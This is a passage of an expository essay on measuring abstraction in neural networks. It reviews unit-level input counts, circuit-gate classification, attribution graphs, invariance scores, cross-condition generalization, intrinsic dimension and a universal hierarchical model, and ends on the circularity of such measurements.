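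Clancy adds two rules of thumb for difficult cases. A group of inputs that must work together is more likely to have its own content than a single input that is enough alone. A unit also probably has no more than two or three unrelated contents, though Clancy says this second rule needs testing.

### The proposed order of work

Researchers first need to locate the boundary between the input side and the output side, so they know whether to count a unit's inputs or its outputs. Clancy expects detectors to become much rarer at the boundary and trigger units to start clustering there. For example, many unrelated situations call for running, so a network does better to connect them all to one running unit than to learn to run separately for each.

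But trigger units occur on the input side too. Clancy expects a cluster of them early in the network, where they produce invariance, and others scattered after that. A researcher who found a cluster halfway through would have to decide which kind it was. Some networks also lack one of the sides. Clancy says a classifier has no real output side, because its output only names what is in the picture, and a picture generator that starts from random noise has no real input side. Clancy also lists the same signs as predictions of the theory, so a researcher who used them to locate the boundary could not then treat finding them there as confirmation.

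The next task is to flag framing signals, which Clancy expects to cause a sudden jump in the input count, like the nose detector's from 225 to 3,600. However, a face detector that combines sixteen patches of 225 pixels also reaches 3,600 in one step. A researcher could try to tell the two apart by checking how many inputs the extra pixels come through, though Clancy doesn't propose this. The face detector receives its pixels through sixteen inputs, while nearly all of the nose detector's extra pixels come through one. If the nose detector usually stays active after that connection is cut, the framing signal was only helping. Even then, the unit might represent the middle of a face and usually recognise it from the nose alone.

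A researcher would flag a unit as an invariance unit by showing that it is a trigger unit and that its alternatives differ along one irrelevant dimension. Clancy thinks this may require knowing only how the alternatives are related, not exactly what they contain. U's alternatives are related by size, but the researcher would still have to judge separately whether size is irrelevant.

Clancy then suggests measuring later units from these invariance units instead of from pixels, because pixels seem the wrong scale for a unit that represents something like justice. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose unit P combines two invariance units that each depend on 900 pixels, and unit Q combines twelve that each depend on 25, with no overlap. P scores higher than Q if we count pixels (1,800 against 300) but lower if we count invariance units (2 against 12).

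If P combines a face and a hand while Q combines twelve short strokes, the pixel count gives the more sensible ranking. Invariance units are a fair scale only if they are about equally abstract, and checking that requires a measure of abstraction. Clancy imagines these units forming layers, which would help if all the units in a layer were similarly abstract.

Changing the starting point corrects the brightness unit's score, which falls from the highest possible to zero because the unit reads pixels directly and depends on no invariance units. But a unit that added up the outputs of all the invariance units would then have the highest score, although it would represent little more than how much the picture contains.

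The table lists what each clue needs. The entries are a reconstruction, since Clancy does not list the clues this way.

| Clue | What it uses | Does it need content? | Does it use the input count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs are active together | Activations over the training set | Only to set thresholds | No |
| How strongly each input drives the unit | Weights and average input values | No | No |
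| Whether the unit is active more or less often than its inputs | Frequencies of activity | Whether the unit has one content or several | No |
| Whether later units distinguish contexts | Effects on later units | No | No |
| Boundary between input side and output side | Where detectors and trigger units concentrate | To tell early trigger units from those that start behaviours | No |
| Framing signal | A sudden jump in the count | Not to flag it, but to confirm it | Yes |
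| Invariance unit | Trigger structure and a relation between the alternatives | A judgment of what is irrelevant | No |
| Measuring from invariance units | The units already flagged | The same judgment | Yes, with a new starting point |

The clues near the top of the table require the least knowledge of what a unit represents, and they separate detectors, trigger units and continuous units. But the objection was about the distinctions further down. The framing clue also uses the count it is supposed to correct, so an error in the attribution method could create a false framing signal or hide a real one.

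### What recent methods can supply

Clancy wrote that the software for these measurements did not exist yet. Since then, researchers working on language models have built tools that do parts of the job.

Chen and colleagues sort a circuit's connections into three types by comparing which ones they find by removing signals and which by restoring them. Connections found only by removal belong to AND gates, which need all their inputs. Connections found only by restoration belong to OR gates, which need any one input. Connections found by both belong to ADDER gates, which add their inputs. The method doesn't require knowing what the components represent, but researchers still have to choose a task and write the altered inputs. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applies the same sorting rule in work on the later stages of training language models.

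To test the sorting, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small and measured how much the output changed. The results matched the definitions of the three gates. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

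The three gates resemble Clancy's detectors, trigger units and continuous units, but the match is imperfect. The inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from components with the same function, which suggests that these components are backups for each other. If two backups are active together and each is enough alone, Clancy would class the unit they feed as continuous, while Chen and colleagues would class it as an OR gate. Together, these conflicting results would identify the backups, which Clancy mentions as a possible role but gives no way to detect.

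Chen and colleagues found different numbers of each gate type depending on their search method. Testing connections one by one gave nearly equal numbers of the three types, while learning which connections to keep gave many more ADDER connections. The choice of method could therefore partly explain a marked drop in detectors, which Clancy uses as the sign of the boundary.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) provide more direct evidence about the boundary in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They sampled 6,800 sparse-autoencoder units from two sizes of the language model Gemma 2 and listed the 20 words or word pieces that each unit's output weights favour most. A unit's input score is the share of its most activating words that are also on this list. To get its output score, they raised the unit's activation while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more likely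 the top-ranked word on the list became.

Units in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third this was reversed. A unit in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. A unit in layer 22 that promoted "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Few units scored high on both. When Arad and colleagues discarded units with low output scores, steering the model towards a chosen concept worked two to three times as well, so the output score does at least partly measure a unit's effect on the model's output.

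This supports Clancy's division into two sides, at least for these models. It also shows that the boundary is wide, because units in the middle layers scored low on both measures. Arad and colleagues suggest that these units have intermediate roles, but the scores may instead fail to detect their roles. A unit that recognised sarcasm and made the reply more cautious might have no typical words in its input or output, so it would score low on both. If the most abstract units are like this, the scores are least informative about the units Clancy most needs to measure.

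Attribution graphs come closest to the tree that Clancy wants to trace. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of learned units that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one word to another. They then draw a graph whose starting points are the words of the prompt and whose end points are the possible next words. The strength of each connection is the activation of the earlier unit multiplied by a weight:

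A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

These strengths add up to the later unit's total before its threshold. This is almost exactly Clancy's second measurement, but for one prompt instead of an average. To find out which inputs are usually active together, one would have to combine graphs for many prompts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, units for Dallas feed units for Texas, and units for the word "capital" feed units that the researchers label "say a capital". Both routes lead to units labelled "say Austin". The "say" units are output-side units in Clancy's sense, because they are best described by their effects.

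Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing groups of units in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" units weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas units' activity with that of California units, the model answered "Sacramento".

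Suppressing either route weakens "say Austin", so it seems to combine its inputs like a detector or a continuous unit. This is a difficulty for Clancy's plan to recognise the start of the output side by its trigger units. It is only one example, but it suggests that a unit's effect on the output is a better clue to which side it is on than how it combines its inputs.

The graphs have gaps that matter for Clancy's method. In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes to each prompt's graph to make up the difference, but nobody can interpret these nodes. A path traced back from a unit can end at one instead of at a word. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

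The graphs also leave out how units influence attention patterns, which is one way a framing signal could work in a language model. When the model completed the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides a library for drawing attribution graphs of popular open models.

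Attribution graphs still require interpretation. A program can calculate the connections without anyone knowing what any unit represents, but Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and grouped the units by hand. They did so before running the suppression tests, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. They also warn that their procedure guarantees some of the effects the graph predicts inside the model, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

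### How far the sudoku comparison holds

A proper sudoku has fixed rules, some digits that are certain from the start, and exactly one solution. A network also has known starting points. In the digit network, researchers know what all 784 inputs and all ten outputs stand for, and in a language model they know the words at both ends. Clancy also expects detectors and trigger units to form first near the two ends of a network, which would make it sensible to work inwards. In a picture generator that starts from noise, researchers know only what the outputs stand for.

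The comparison with sudoku is weaker for the rules. A network's arithmetic is fixed and completely known, but it doesn't specify each unit's role. To infer roles from the arithmetic, Clancy relies on generalisations such as "framing signals cause a jump in the count" and "invariance units cluster early". Unlike the sudoku rule that a row can never contain two 7s, any of these generalisations may have exceptions, and nobody knows how many.

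The comparison fails because the clues may not have a unique solution. All these clues can fit two accounts of U, that it ignores size or that it groups animals. Researchers don't always get one answer even when they ask only which connections matter for a task. Chen and colleagues ran each search from 30 random starting points and got circuits that varied. Combining removal with restoration reduced the variation. On a task about who receives a drink, it reduced the average difference between circuits of 1,000 connections by about 90 connections for the method that learns which connections to keep.

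If a researcher wrongly flags U as an invariance unit and measures later units from it, every later score changes. Unlike a sudoku solver who enters a wrong digit, the researcher may never reach a contradiction that reveals the mistake.

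## Measures of abstraction that do not interpret single units

Both of Clancy's replies defend the input count, but other researchers have measured abstraction without counting inputs or asking what any unit represents. Some test how a network's activity responds to a distinction chosen in advance, such as shape or size. Others use only a record of a layer's activity. Choosing a distinction is much easier than interpreting a unit, because a researcher can decide to study shape before knowing whether any unit represents it. But the score measures only how the network treats shape, and the researcher still has to decide whether shape matters.

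### Tolerance of chosen changes

In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an invariance score for single units. The researcher sets a threshold for when the unit is active, finds inputs that activate it strongly, and transforms them in small steps, for example by shifting or rotating a picture. The score is

S = L / G

where L is the share of transformed inputs that activate the unit and G is the share of ordinary inputs that do.

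Suppose a face unit is active on 0.1% of ordinary pictures, and on 80% of the pictures made by gradually turning the head of the person it responds to. Its score is 0.8/0.001, or 800. The unit with zero weights and a bias of 1 scores 1, because it is active on every picture. Plain invariance would rank that unit highest, so dividing by G improves the measure. The brightness unit also scores about 1 if its threshold is low.

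Goodfellow and colleagues used the score to compare two kinds of network and found that depth alone did not produce much invariance. In stacked autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs, invariance rose only modestly with depth. It rose substantially with each layer in convolutional deep belief networks, which apply the same small detectors across the whole image.

But dividing by G can hide differences in invariance. In the paw-print example, the detector for small prints is active on 2% of pictures and a third of the resized prints, so it scores 0.333/0.02, or about 16.7. Unit U is active on 6% of pictures and all of the resized prints, so it scores 1/0.06, also about 16.7. The two units tie, although only U tolerates changes in size. A fair comparison needs thresholds that make units equally active on ordinary pictures. Even then, if we raise the brightness unit's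 threshold until only the brightest 1% of pictures activate it, a quarter turn still leaves its activation unchanged. It therefore scores 1/0.01, or 100, for rotation, the highest score possible for a unit that is active on 1% of pictures.

Researchers choose which transformations to test. To call a unit's tolerance of them abstraction, researchers must also judge that the transformations change only details worth discarding.

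### Correlation with the class of the image

Roman Ilin, Thomas Watson and Robert Kozma suggested in 2017 that a layer is more abstract the more closely its activity correlates with the class of the image. In a simple version, one records whether the two images in each pair belong to the same class and how similar the layer's activity is for both, then correlates the two measures across pairs.

The result depends on the choice of labels. A layer that groups pictures by digit would score well with the labels 0 to 9 and less well with the labels "odd" and "even", although its activity is the same in both tests. A rise towards the output is also expected, because training a classifier pushes its last layers to match the labels. The correlation does not count concepts that the labels leave out, such as airplanes, which one unit in Bau and colleagues' scene classifier had learned to detect.

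A further weakness of a high correlation is that a layer can separate two classes well without representing the difference between them in a way that extends to new cases. Neuroscientists have studied this problem closely.

### Whether a distinction carries over to new conditions

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines abstraction by how well a linear classifier generalizes to new conditions. To test whether a layer represents "odd" abstractly, for example, one could train the classifier to separate odd from even digits using only 1 to 4, then test it on 5 to 8. If it still works, the layer represents oddness in a similar way for small and large digits. Cross-condition generalization performance is the classifier's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, averaged over the possible ways to divide the conditions.

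A related measure, the parallelism score, is the cosine that Yang and colleagues use as their abstraction score. For oddness, it is the cosine between the direction from even to odd among small digits and the direction from even to odd among large ones. If the average activities for the four groups of digits lie at the corners of a square, with odd and even on opposite sides, the score is 1. If they lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the score is 0. A linear classifier trained on all four groups can separate odd from even in both arrangements, so its accuracy cannot distinguish them.

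Bernardi and colleagues tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear classifier could read almost any of these groupings from the second hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96. But it generalized better than chance to digits left out of its training for only two groupings, the two the network had learned to report. Measuring only whether a grouping was readable would not have distinguished these two from the rest.

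They found the same gap in the brain. Two monkeys learned a task in which the correct responses to four pictures changed without warning every 50 to 70 trials, so the animals had to keep track of which set of rules applied. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Shortly after a picture appeared, a classifier could identify the current rules from one of the prefrontal areas with about 90% accuracy, but it did no better than chance on conditions left out of its training. Just before a picture appeared, classifiers did generalize to left-out conditions in all three areas, but less well on trials where the monkey then made a mistake. Accuracy with no conditions left out was not significantly lower on those trials, which suggests that generalization to left-out conditions captures something the animals use.

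Testing all 35 groupings also reduces the need to choose a distinction in advance, but someone still has to choose the eight digits as the conditions rather than, say, eight handwriting styles. The approach also requires much more computation as conditions are added, since 16 conditions can be split into two equal groups in 6,435 ways and 20 conditions in 92,378. For a language model trained on all kinds of text, there is no natural list of conditions.

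A score below chance can also be evidence of shared structure. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* describes a classifier that learned to tell from brain activity whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right. Its accuracy was 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the person was chasing, and 0.32 for the prey the person was not chasing. A classifier that failed to generalize would score about 0.5. The score of 0.32 arose because the brain represented the person's own position and that of the unchased prey along nearly the same direction, but with left and right swapped. A researcher who expected only positive transfer would miss this structure.

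### When training produces parallel directions

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) found that networks develop this geometry when they learn several tasks at once. The geometry then helps them learn new tasks from few examples. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) proves that this geometry must appear under certain conditions.

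Wang, Johnston and Fusi's basic case is a network with one hidden layer and several yes-or-no labels, such as "odd" and "large", with every combination equally common. Training minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on large weights. They list each hidden unit's totals, before the activation function, on every training example, rather than analysing the weights directly. They show that the best achievable error depends only on the collection of these lists. Allowing any distribution of lists makes the problem convex, so no local solution is worse than the best one, and they can solve it exactly for these labels.

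For ReLU networks, the solution has a simple form. Write K(x, x′) for the inner product of the layer's activity on two inputs, which is a measure of their similarity. At every optimum,

K(x, x′) = 2b × (number of labels that x and x′ share)

where b is a constant. The digits 1 and 3 are both odd and small, so they share two labels. The digits 1 and 2 share one, and 1 and 6 share none. These similarities place the four groups at the corners of a square, so the parallelism score is exactly 1. The proof requires at least two hidden units per label. It also requires inputs that are uncorrelated with one another, or whose structure matches the labels at least as strongly as anything else.

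The theorem also holds for arbitrary labels, provided that the inputs are uncorrelated and the labels divide the examples evenly. If a trainer replaced "odd" with the category "1, 4, 6 or 7", the best possible network would also represent that category with a parallelism score of 1. The score therefore measures how consistently a layer represents a distinction, not whether the distinction is abstract in the ordinary sense, as "mammal" is more abstract than "dog".

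Yang and colleagues extend the theory from the optimum to the course of training, and to labels and inputs that are less tidy. For two concepts, shape and colour, they compare how strongly the data separate squares from circles with how strongly shape and colour interact. An interaction means that the difference between squares and circles itself depends on colour. If ν is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape, a network with one hidden layer and no activation functions ends training with a score of

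α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ describes the inputs and ν_y the targets. With νₓ = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, the final score is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If either ratio is zero, the final score is 1.

Real networks often fall short of that. When Yang and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on images of three-dimensional shapes, the score rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. ReLU makes the final score depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. In one extreme case of their theory, with perfectly clean targets but a very strong interaction in the inputs, the score goes to −1.

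They also derive what a given score is worth to someone who trains a classifier on red shapes and applies it to blue ones. The expected error is approximately

P(error) ≈ Φ(−α · ‖u‖ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖u‖ is the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles, and σ is the spread of individual blue examples along the classifier's direction. If ‖u‖ is four times σ, a score of 1 gives an error of about 2%, a score of 0.5 gives 16%, and a score of 0 gives 50%. Few proposed measures of abstraction have such a definite practical meaning.

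In the theory, activation functions weaken abstraction, so removing one should strengthen it. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the activation function in a single block of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, and measuring 18 bilingual concepts, such as the direction from English words to their Spanish translations. The score rose for all 18. Classifiers transferred as well or better for 17 of them, though accuracy improved by only about one percentage point on average. The test required 80 word pairs for each concept but no knowledge of what any unit represented.

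### The dimension of a layer's activity

Measuring intrinsic dimension requires no labels, transformations or word pairs. A layer with 4,096 units produces 4,096 numbers for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The points usually do not fill that space. They may lie near a curved surface on which far fewer coordinates specify a position, just as latitude and longitude specify a position on the Earth's surface, which curves through three dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface.

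One way to estimate it uses only the distances between neighbouring points. For each point, let μ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly over a small region of dimension d, then

P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. In 20 dimensions, only about one point in a million does. We can therefore estimate the dimension d from μ, the ratio of the second distance to the first. The best estimate from N points is N divided by the sum of ln μ. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) explains a refinement called Gride, which compares the distances to the neighbours numbered k and 2k instead. Noise makes the dimension look too high at short distances, and larger values of k reduce this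 effect. If k is too large, the curvature of the surface distorts the estimate, so researchers look for a range of k over which the estimate hardly changes.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied Gride to five language models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. They gave the models passages of 20 words and word pieces from three collections of text and recorded each layer's activity at the end of the passage. The estimated dimension was always on the order of tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models, it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

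Two controls show that the peak depends on learned structure. It did not appear in an untrained model, and it shrank greatly when the researchers shuffled the words, which kept the vocabulary but destroyed grammar and meaning. The shrinkage is reassuring because disordered text could have spread the points out and raised the dimension instead.

Intrinsic dimension depends on the shape of the cloud of points and not on which input produced which point, so a peak in it does not by itself show abstraction. Suppose the activity that 10,000 passages produce in a layer were randomly reassigned among the passages. The set of points would be the same, and so would the intrinsic dimension, although the layer's activity would no longer reflect which passage the model had read. By contrast, a classifier trained on some conditions and tested on others would fail on the reassigned activity.

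Cheng and colleagues therefore tested what the layers contain by training small classifiers on labelled examples to answer questions about a sentence from one layer's activity. Accuracy on superficial questions, such as the sentence's length or whether it contains a certain word, fell as the dimension rose towards its peak. Accuracy on deeper questions, such as whether two words have been swapped or whether one word makes no sense in context, reached or nearly reached its maximum within the peak. The layers in the peak were also the first from which a simple classifier could reliably judge whether a film review was positive or a comment toxic. These results justify the word "abstraction" in the paper's title, but they depend on people deciding which questions are superficial and which are deep.

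Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, models predicted text better when the peak started at an earlier layer (a rank correlation of 0.65 between starting layer and prediction error). They also tended to predict better when the peak was higher, but the correlation between peak height and prediction error was weaker (−0.46) and could easily be chance.

### What else a high dimension could mean

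Results from image models suggest the opposite. Doimo examined Image GPT, a network that learned to generate pictures without labels, and found that pictures of the same class of object became neighbours in the middle of the network, where the intrinsic dimension was lowest. Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues had likewise found in 2023 that semantic information comes together as the dimension falls. Cheng and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from method, since Valeriani's group averaged activity over the whole sequence and judged meaning by each point's nearest neighbours. Even so, a researcher who saw only a curve of dimension by layer would not know whether to look for abstraction where the dimension is highest or where it is lowest.

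Research on parallel directions also seems to link abstraction to a low dimension. Wang, Johnston and Fusi describe abstract representations as low-dimensional, and their square has one dimension fewer than the tetrahedron. Both findings can be true, because a layer that represented twenty independent distinctions, each along its own direction, could have a parallelism score of 1 for all of them and a dimension of about 20. A high dimension may show that a layer represents many things, while parallelism measures how consistently it represents each one.

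In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interpret dimension as a sign of complexity. They reproduced the peak in six language models and then compared minimally different sentences. One set joined four clauses with "and", as in "the blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The other used "that", so that each clause was nested inside the one before. The nested sentences had a clearly higher dimension in all six models from around the peak onwards. Sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") had a higher dimension than those with a clause at the end until about the peak, after which the difference disappeared or, in four of the six models, reversed. Ambiguous sentences tended to have a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones.

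Nesting the clauses of a sentence about a babbling blacksmith does not make it more abstract. If the same number rises with nesting, ambiguity and, as Baroni and colleagues also report, mostly with input length, then "abstraction" is only one of several names for what it measures. "Complexity" fits these experiments better, though the classifier results show that networks often do complex processing and extract meaning in the same layers.

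Dimension is also a poor basis for comparing whole models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the peak dimension was about 19 to 22 in all six models it tested, although the number of values per layer ranged from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found that better-performing Llama models had a lower dimension in their last layer, but concluded that dimension is a weak proxy for how well a model generalizes.

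In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) used each layer of four language models to predict the brain activity of three people who had listened to about 20 hours of podcasts in a scanner. Layers with a higher dimension generally gave better predictions. The correlation between dimension and prediction quality was between 0.82 and 0.96 for eleven of the twelve combinations of model and method for estimating dimension. It was −0.05 for the twelfth, a linear method applied to the model Pythia, so the choice of method can occasionally remove the effect.

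A larger study, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), covered six language models and three speech models. In seven of them, a layer's dimension and its accuracy in predicting brain scans had a rank correlation of at least 0.82 across layers. The correlation was 0.33 for the smallest Pythia model and −0.14 for one of the speech models. The study also tested whether layers match the brain because they are good at predicting the next word. On the scanner data, once dimension was taken into account, a layer's ability to predict the next word had practically no further effect on how well it matched the brain. Training models to predict brain activity directly increased both their dimension and their semantic content.

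This is good evidence that dimension tracks something important about how language models process meaning. But a layer could match the brain without being abstract, since people listening to a podcast also process sound, grammar and emotion. The training experiment shows that fitting a model to the brain raises the dimension, but not whether raising the dimension would make a layer more abstract. The layer that best matches the brain may also not be exactly where dimension peaks. In two more recent models, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that the match with people's visual brain areas was best just after the last high-dimensional phase.

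### Comparing a layer with a universal model

Most measures of abstraction are relative, comparing one layer with another. *Absolute abstraction* (Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues, 2024) proposes an endpoint. As a network learns from broader data and processes them in more layers, the paper proposes that the statistics of its deepest layers should approach a single universal pattern that no longer depends on what the data are about. A layer's distance from that pattern then measures how abstract it is.

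They derive the pattern with a method from physics, the renormalisation group, which repeatedly discards fine detail and rescales what is left. Imagine a layer of n units that are each on or off, in order from the broadest feature to the most detailed. When the data expand to cover a wider world, three things happen in their model:

1. A new and broader feature appears, which is on half of the time and independent of all the others.
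2. With a certain probability, all features reset to off. This probability is just large enough to keep the average number of bits needed to describe a state the same.
3. The most detailed feature disappears, so that the layer has n units again.

Repeating these steps always leads to the same final distribution for a given number of bits, whatever the layer looked like at first. That distribution is closely related to the Hierarchical Feature Model, in which the probability of a state s is

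h(s) = e^(−g·m(s)) / Z

Here m(s) is the position of the most detailed feature that is on, g sets how quickly detailed states become rare, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three units and g = ln 4, the probability is about 70% for the state with everything off and 17% for the state with only the broadest feature on. It is about 4.3% for each of the two states in which the second feature is the most detailed one on, and about 1.1% for each of the four states in which the third feature is on.

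To score a real layer, the researchers record how often each combination of on and off occurs, then use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far this distribution is from the model's. A score of zero means a perfect match. The units of a real layer come in no particular order, so the researchers must first find the order that fits best. Twelve units have about 479 million possible orders, so a program keeps swapping pairs of units until no swap improves the fit. The procedure also chooses which of each unit's two values counts as "off" and fits g.

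Orientale Caputo and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with sets of simple pictures. In one experiment, autoencoders compressed each picture into a layer of 12 on-or-off values. The data grew from handwritten 2s to shifted and rotated 2s, then to all digits, then to letters, and finally to letters and clothing. This layer came closer to the universal pattern with each broader data set and each added layer. In the deepest network whose states they list, trained on the broadest data, the ten most common states were the ten most probable under the model.

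Their other experiment, with ten-layer deep belief networks, gave less consistent results. The distance generally fell with both depth and breadth, but at a given depth it fell and then rose as the data became broader. Adding photographs to one network's training data made its representation collapse, which the researchers attribute to the network's limited capacity.

The result supports their prediction about statistics, but it is less clear that the statistics indicate abstraction. If g is zero, every state is equally probable, so a layer whose units switch on and off independently and with equal probability matches the model perfectly. If g is very large, only the state with every unit off remains probable, so a dead layer matches almost perfectly as well. Both cases can be identified from the fitted value of g, which should therefore always be reported with the distance. But g would not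 help identify a layer that assigned its states to the wrong pictures. As with intrinsic dimension, randomly exchanging states among the pictures would leave the score unchanged, because it depends only on how often each state occurs.

For a layer that fits the model well, the fitted order of the units mostly repeats how often each unit is active, which is its generality. The order looks like a ranking by abstraction that needs no interpretation, but broader features in the model are always on more often than detailed ones. With three units and g = ln 4, they are on about 24%, 11% and 4% of the time, from broadest to most detailed.

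### From layers back to units

None of these measures requires knowing what a unit represents, so they avoid the objection to the input count. However, most of them avoid it by describing layers or directions instead of units, and they are meaningless when applied to a single unit.

With one unit, the two directions for oddness are two numbers, and the cosine between them can only be 1 or −1. The brightness unit would score a perfect 1 for oddness if odd digits used slightly more ink than even ones, among both small and large digits. The intrinsic dimension of a single varying number is 1, whatever the unit does. The Hierarchical Feature Model with one unit can match any frequency of activity exactly, so every unit's distance from the model is zero. For example, a unit that is on 10% of the time fits with g = ln 9.

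We also cannot simply divide a layer's score among its units. Rotating the whole space of a layer's activity preserves all distances and angles, as well as the parallelism score and the intrinsic dimension, but each unit then carries a different mixture of what the old units carried. Bernardi and colleagues found such mixtures in the monkeys' brains, where few neurons responded to only one aspect of the task. In Wang, Johnston and Fusi's ideal ReLU network, by contrast, the units fall into separate groups for odd, even, large and small digits. The layer's geometry matches the contents of its units in that network, but only because training found the best possible solution to a very orderly problem.

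The invariance score does apply to single units, and one could also correlate a single unit's activity with a class. A person has to choose the transformations for the invariance score and the labels for the correlation. The table compares the five approaches.

| Measure | What it describes | What it needs besides activity | Where a judgment about what matters enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance score (Goodfellow and colleagues) | A unit | Transformations, a threshold | Choosing which changes a unit should ignore |
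| Correlation with class (Ilin, Watson and Kozma) | A layer | Class labels | Choosing the classes |
| Transfer and parallelism (Bernardi and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | A distinction within a layer | Examples sorted by condition | Choosing the conditions |
| Intrinsic dimension (Cheng and colleagues) | A layer | A sample of inputs, a neighbourhood size | Calling a high dimension "abstraction" |
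| Distance from a universal model (Orientale Caputo and colleagues) | A layer | A sample of inputs, on-or-off units, a fitted order | Calling the model's statistics "abstract" |

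## When mutual dependence is circular and when it is not

Most measures that need no interpretation describe whole layers, so scoring single units requires something like the input count. Correcting that count requires knowing the unit's role, but some clues to the role come from the count itself, such as a sudden jump that suggests a framing signal. Whether this makes the method circular depends on what "circular" means.

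### Three kinds of circle

A definition is circular if it includes the term it defines. For example, "an abstract unit is a unit that represents something abstract" is no help in recognising one. A justification is circular if it depends, directly or indirectly, on its own conclusion, as when an employer trusts an applicant because of their references, and trusts the references because the applicant vouches for the people who wrote them.

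A repeated calculation can look circular too, because each of two estimates is used to correct the other. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, course notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, describes a problem Fahrenheit met when mixing fluids of different temperatures. The vessel warms or cools the mixture unless it starts at the mixture's temperature, which is what Fahrenheit was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment.

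Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 60 °C, and the vessel accounts for a fifth of the total heat capacity. A vessel that starts at temperature T then gives a reading of

T′ = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × T

Successive readings are 58, 59.6 and 59.92 °C when the starting temperature is 50 °C, and 48, 57.6 and 59.52 °C when it is 0 °C. Both series approach 60 °C because the fluids determine four-fifths of each reading regardless of the vessel. If the vessel determined the whole reading, T′ would equal T, and the experiment would confirm any starting temperature.

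The bare input count is not circular in any of these ways, because it is defined in terms of inputs, influence and a threshold, not abstraction. Computing the full ratio also requires knowing which inputs are relevant to a unit's content. This one-way dependence can make the measurement impossible, but not circular.

The definitions of noise and representation, however, are circular. For Clancy, a difference is noise only if it doesn't matter to what the unit represents. The contrast with orange and red, for example, is part of what a green traffic light means, so it isn't noise. We can't tell whether size is noise for unit U without knowing whether U represents paw prints of any size or three kinds of animal, and we can't tell which of these it represents without knowing whether size is noise. Only information from outside these two definitions, such as the labels in the training data, can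 tell us.

Averaging the count uses no interpretation, so it isn't circular either, but an argument for it could be. Someone could infer from U's low average that U adds no abstraction and so must only ignore size, then use that conclusion to justify averaging, even though units that group also get low averages.

Clancy intends the clue procedure as a series of corrections, but it becomes circular if every check on a label relies on that label.

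### How thermometers escaped the circle

The closest precedent is the history of the thermometer. People can't see temperature, so they infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law that connects height to temperature, but testing that law seems to require already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means concerning laws). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives another common name, the problem of coordination.

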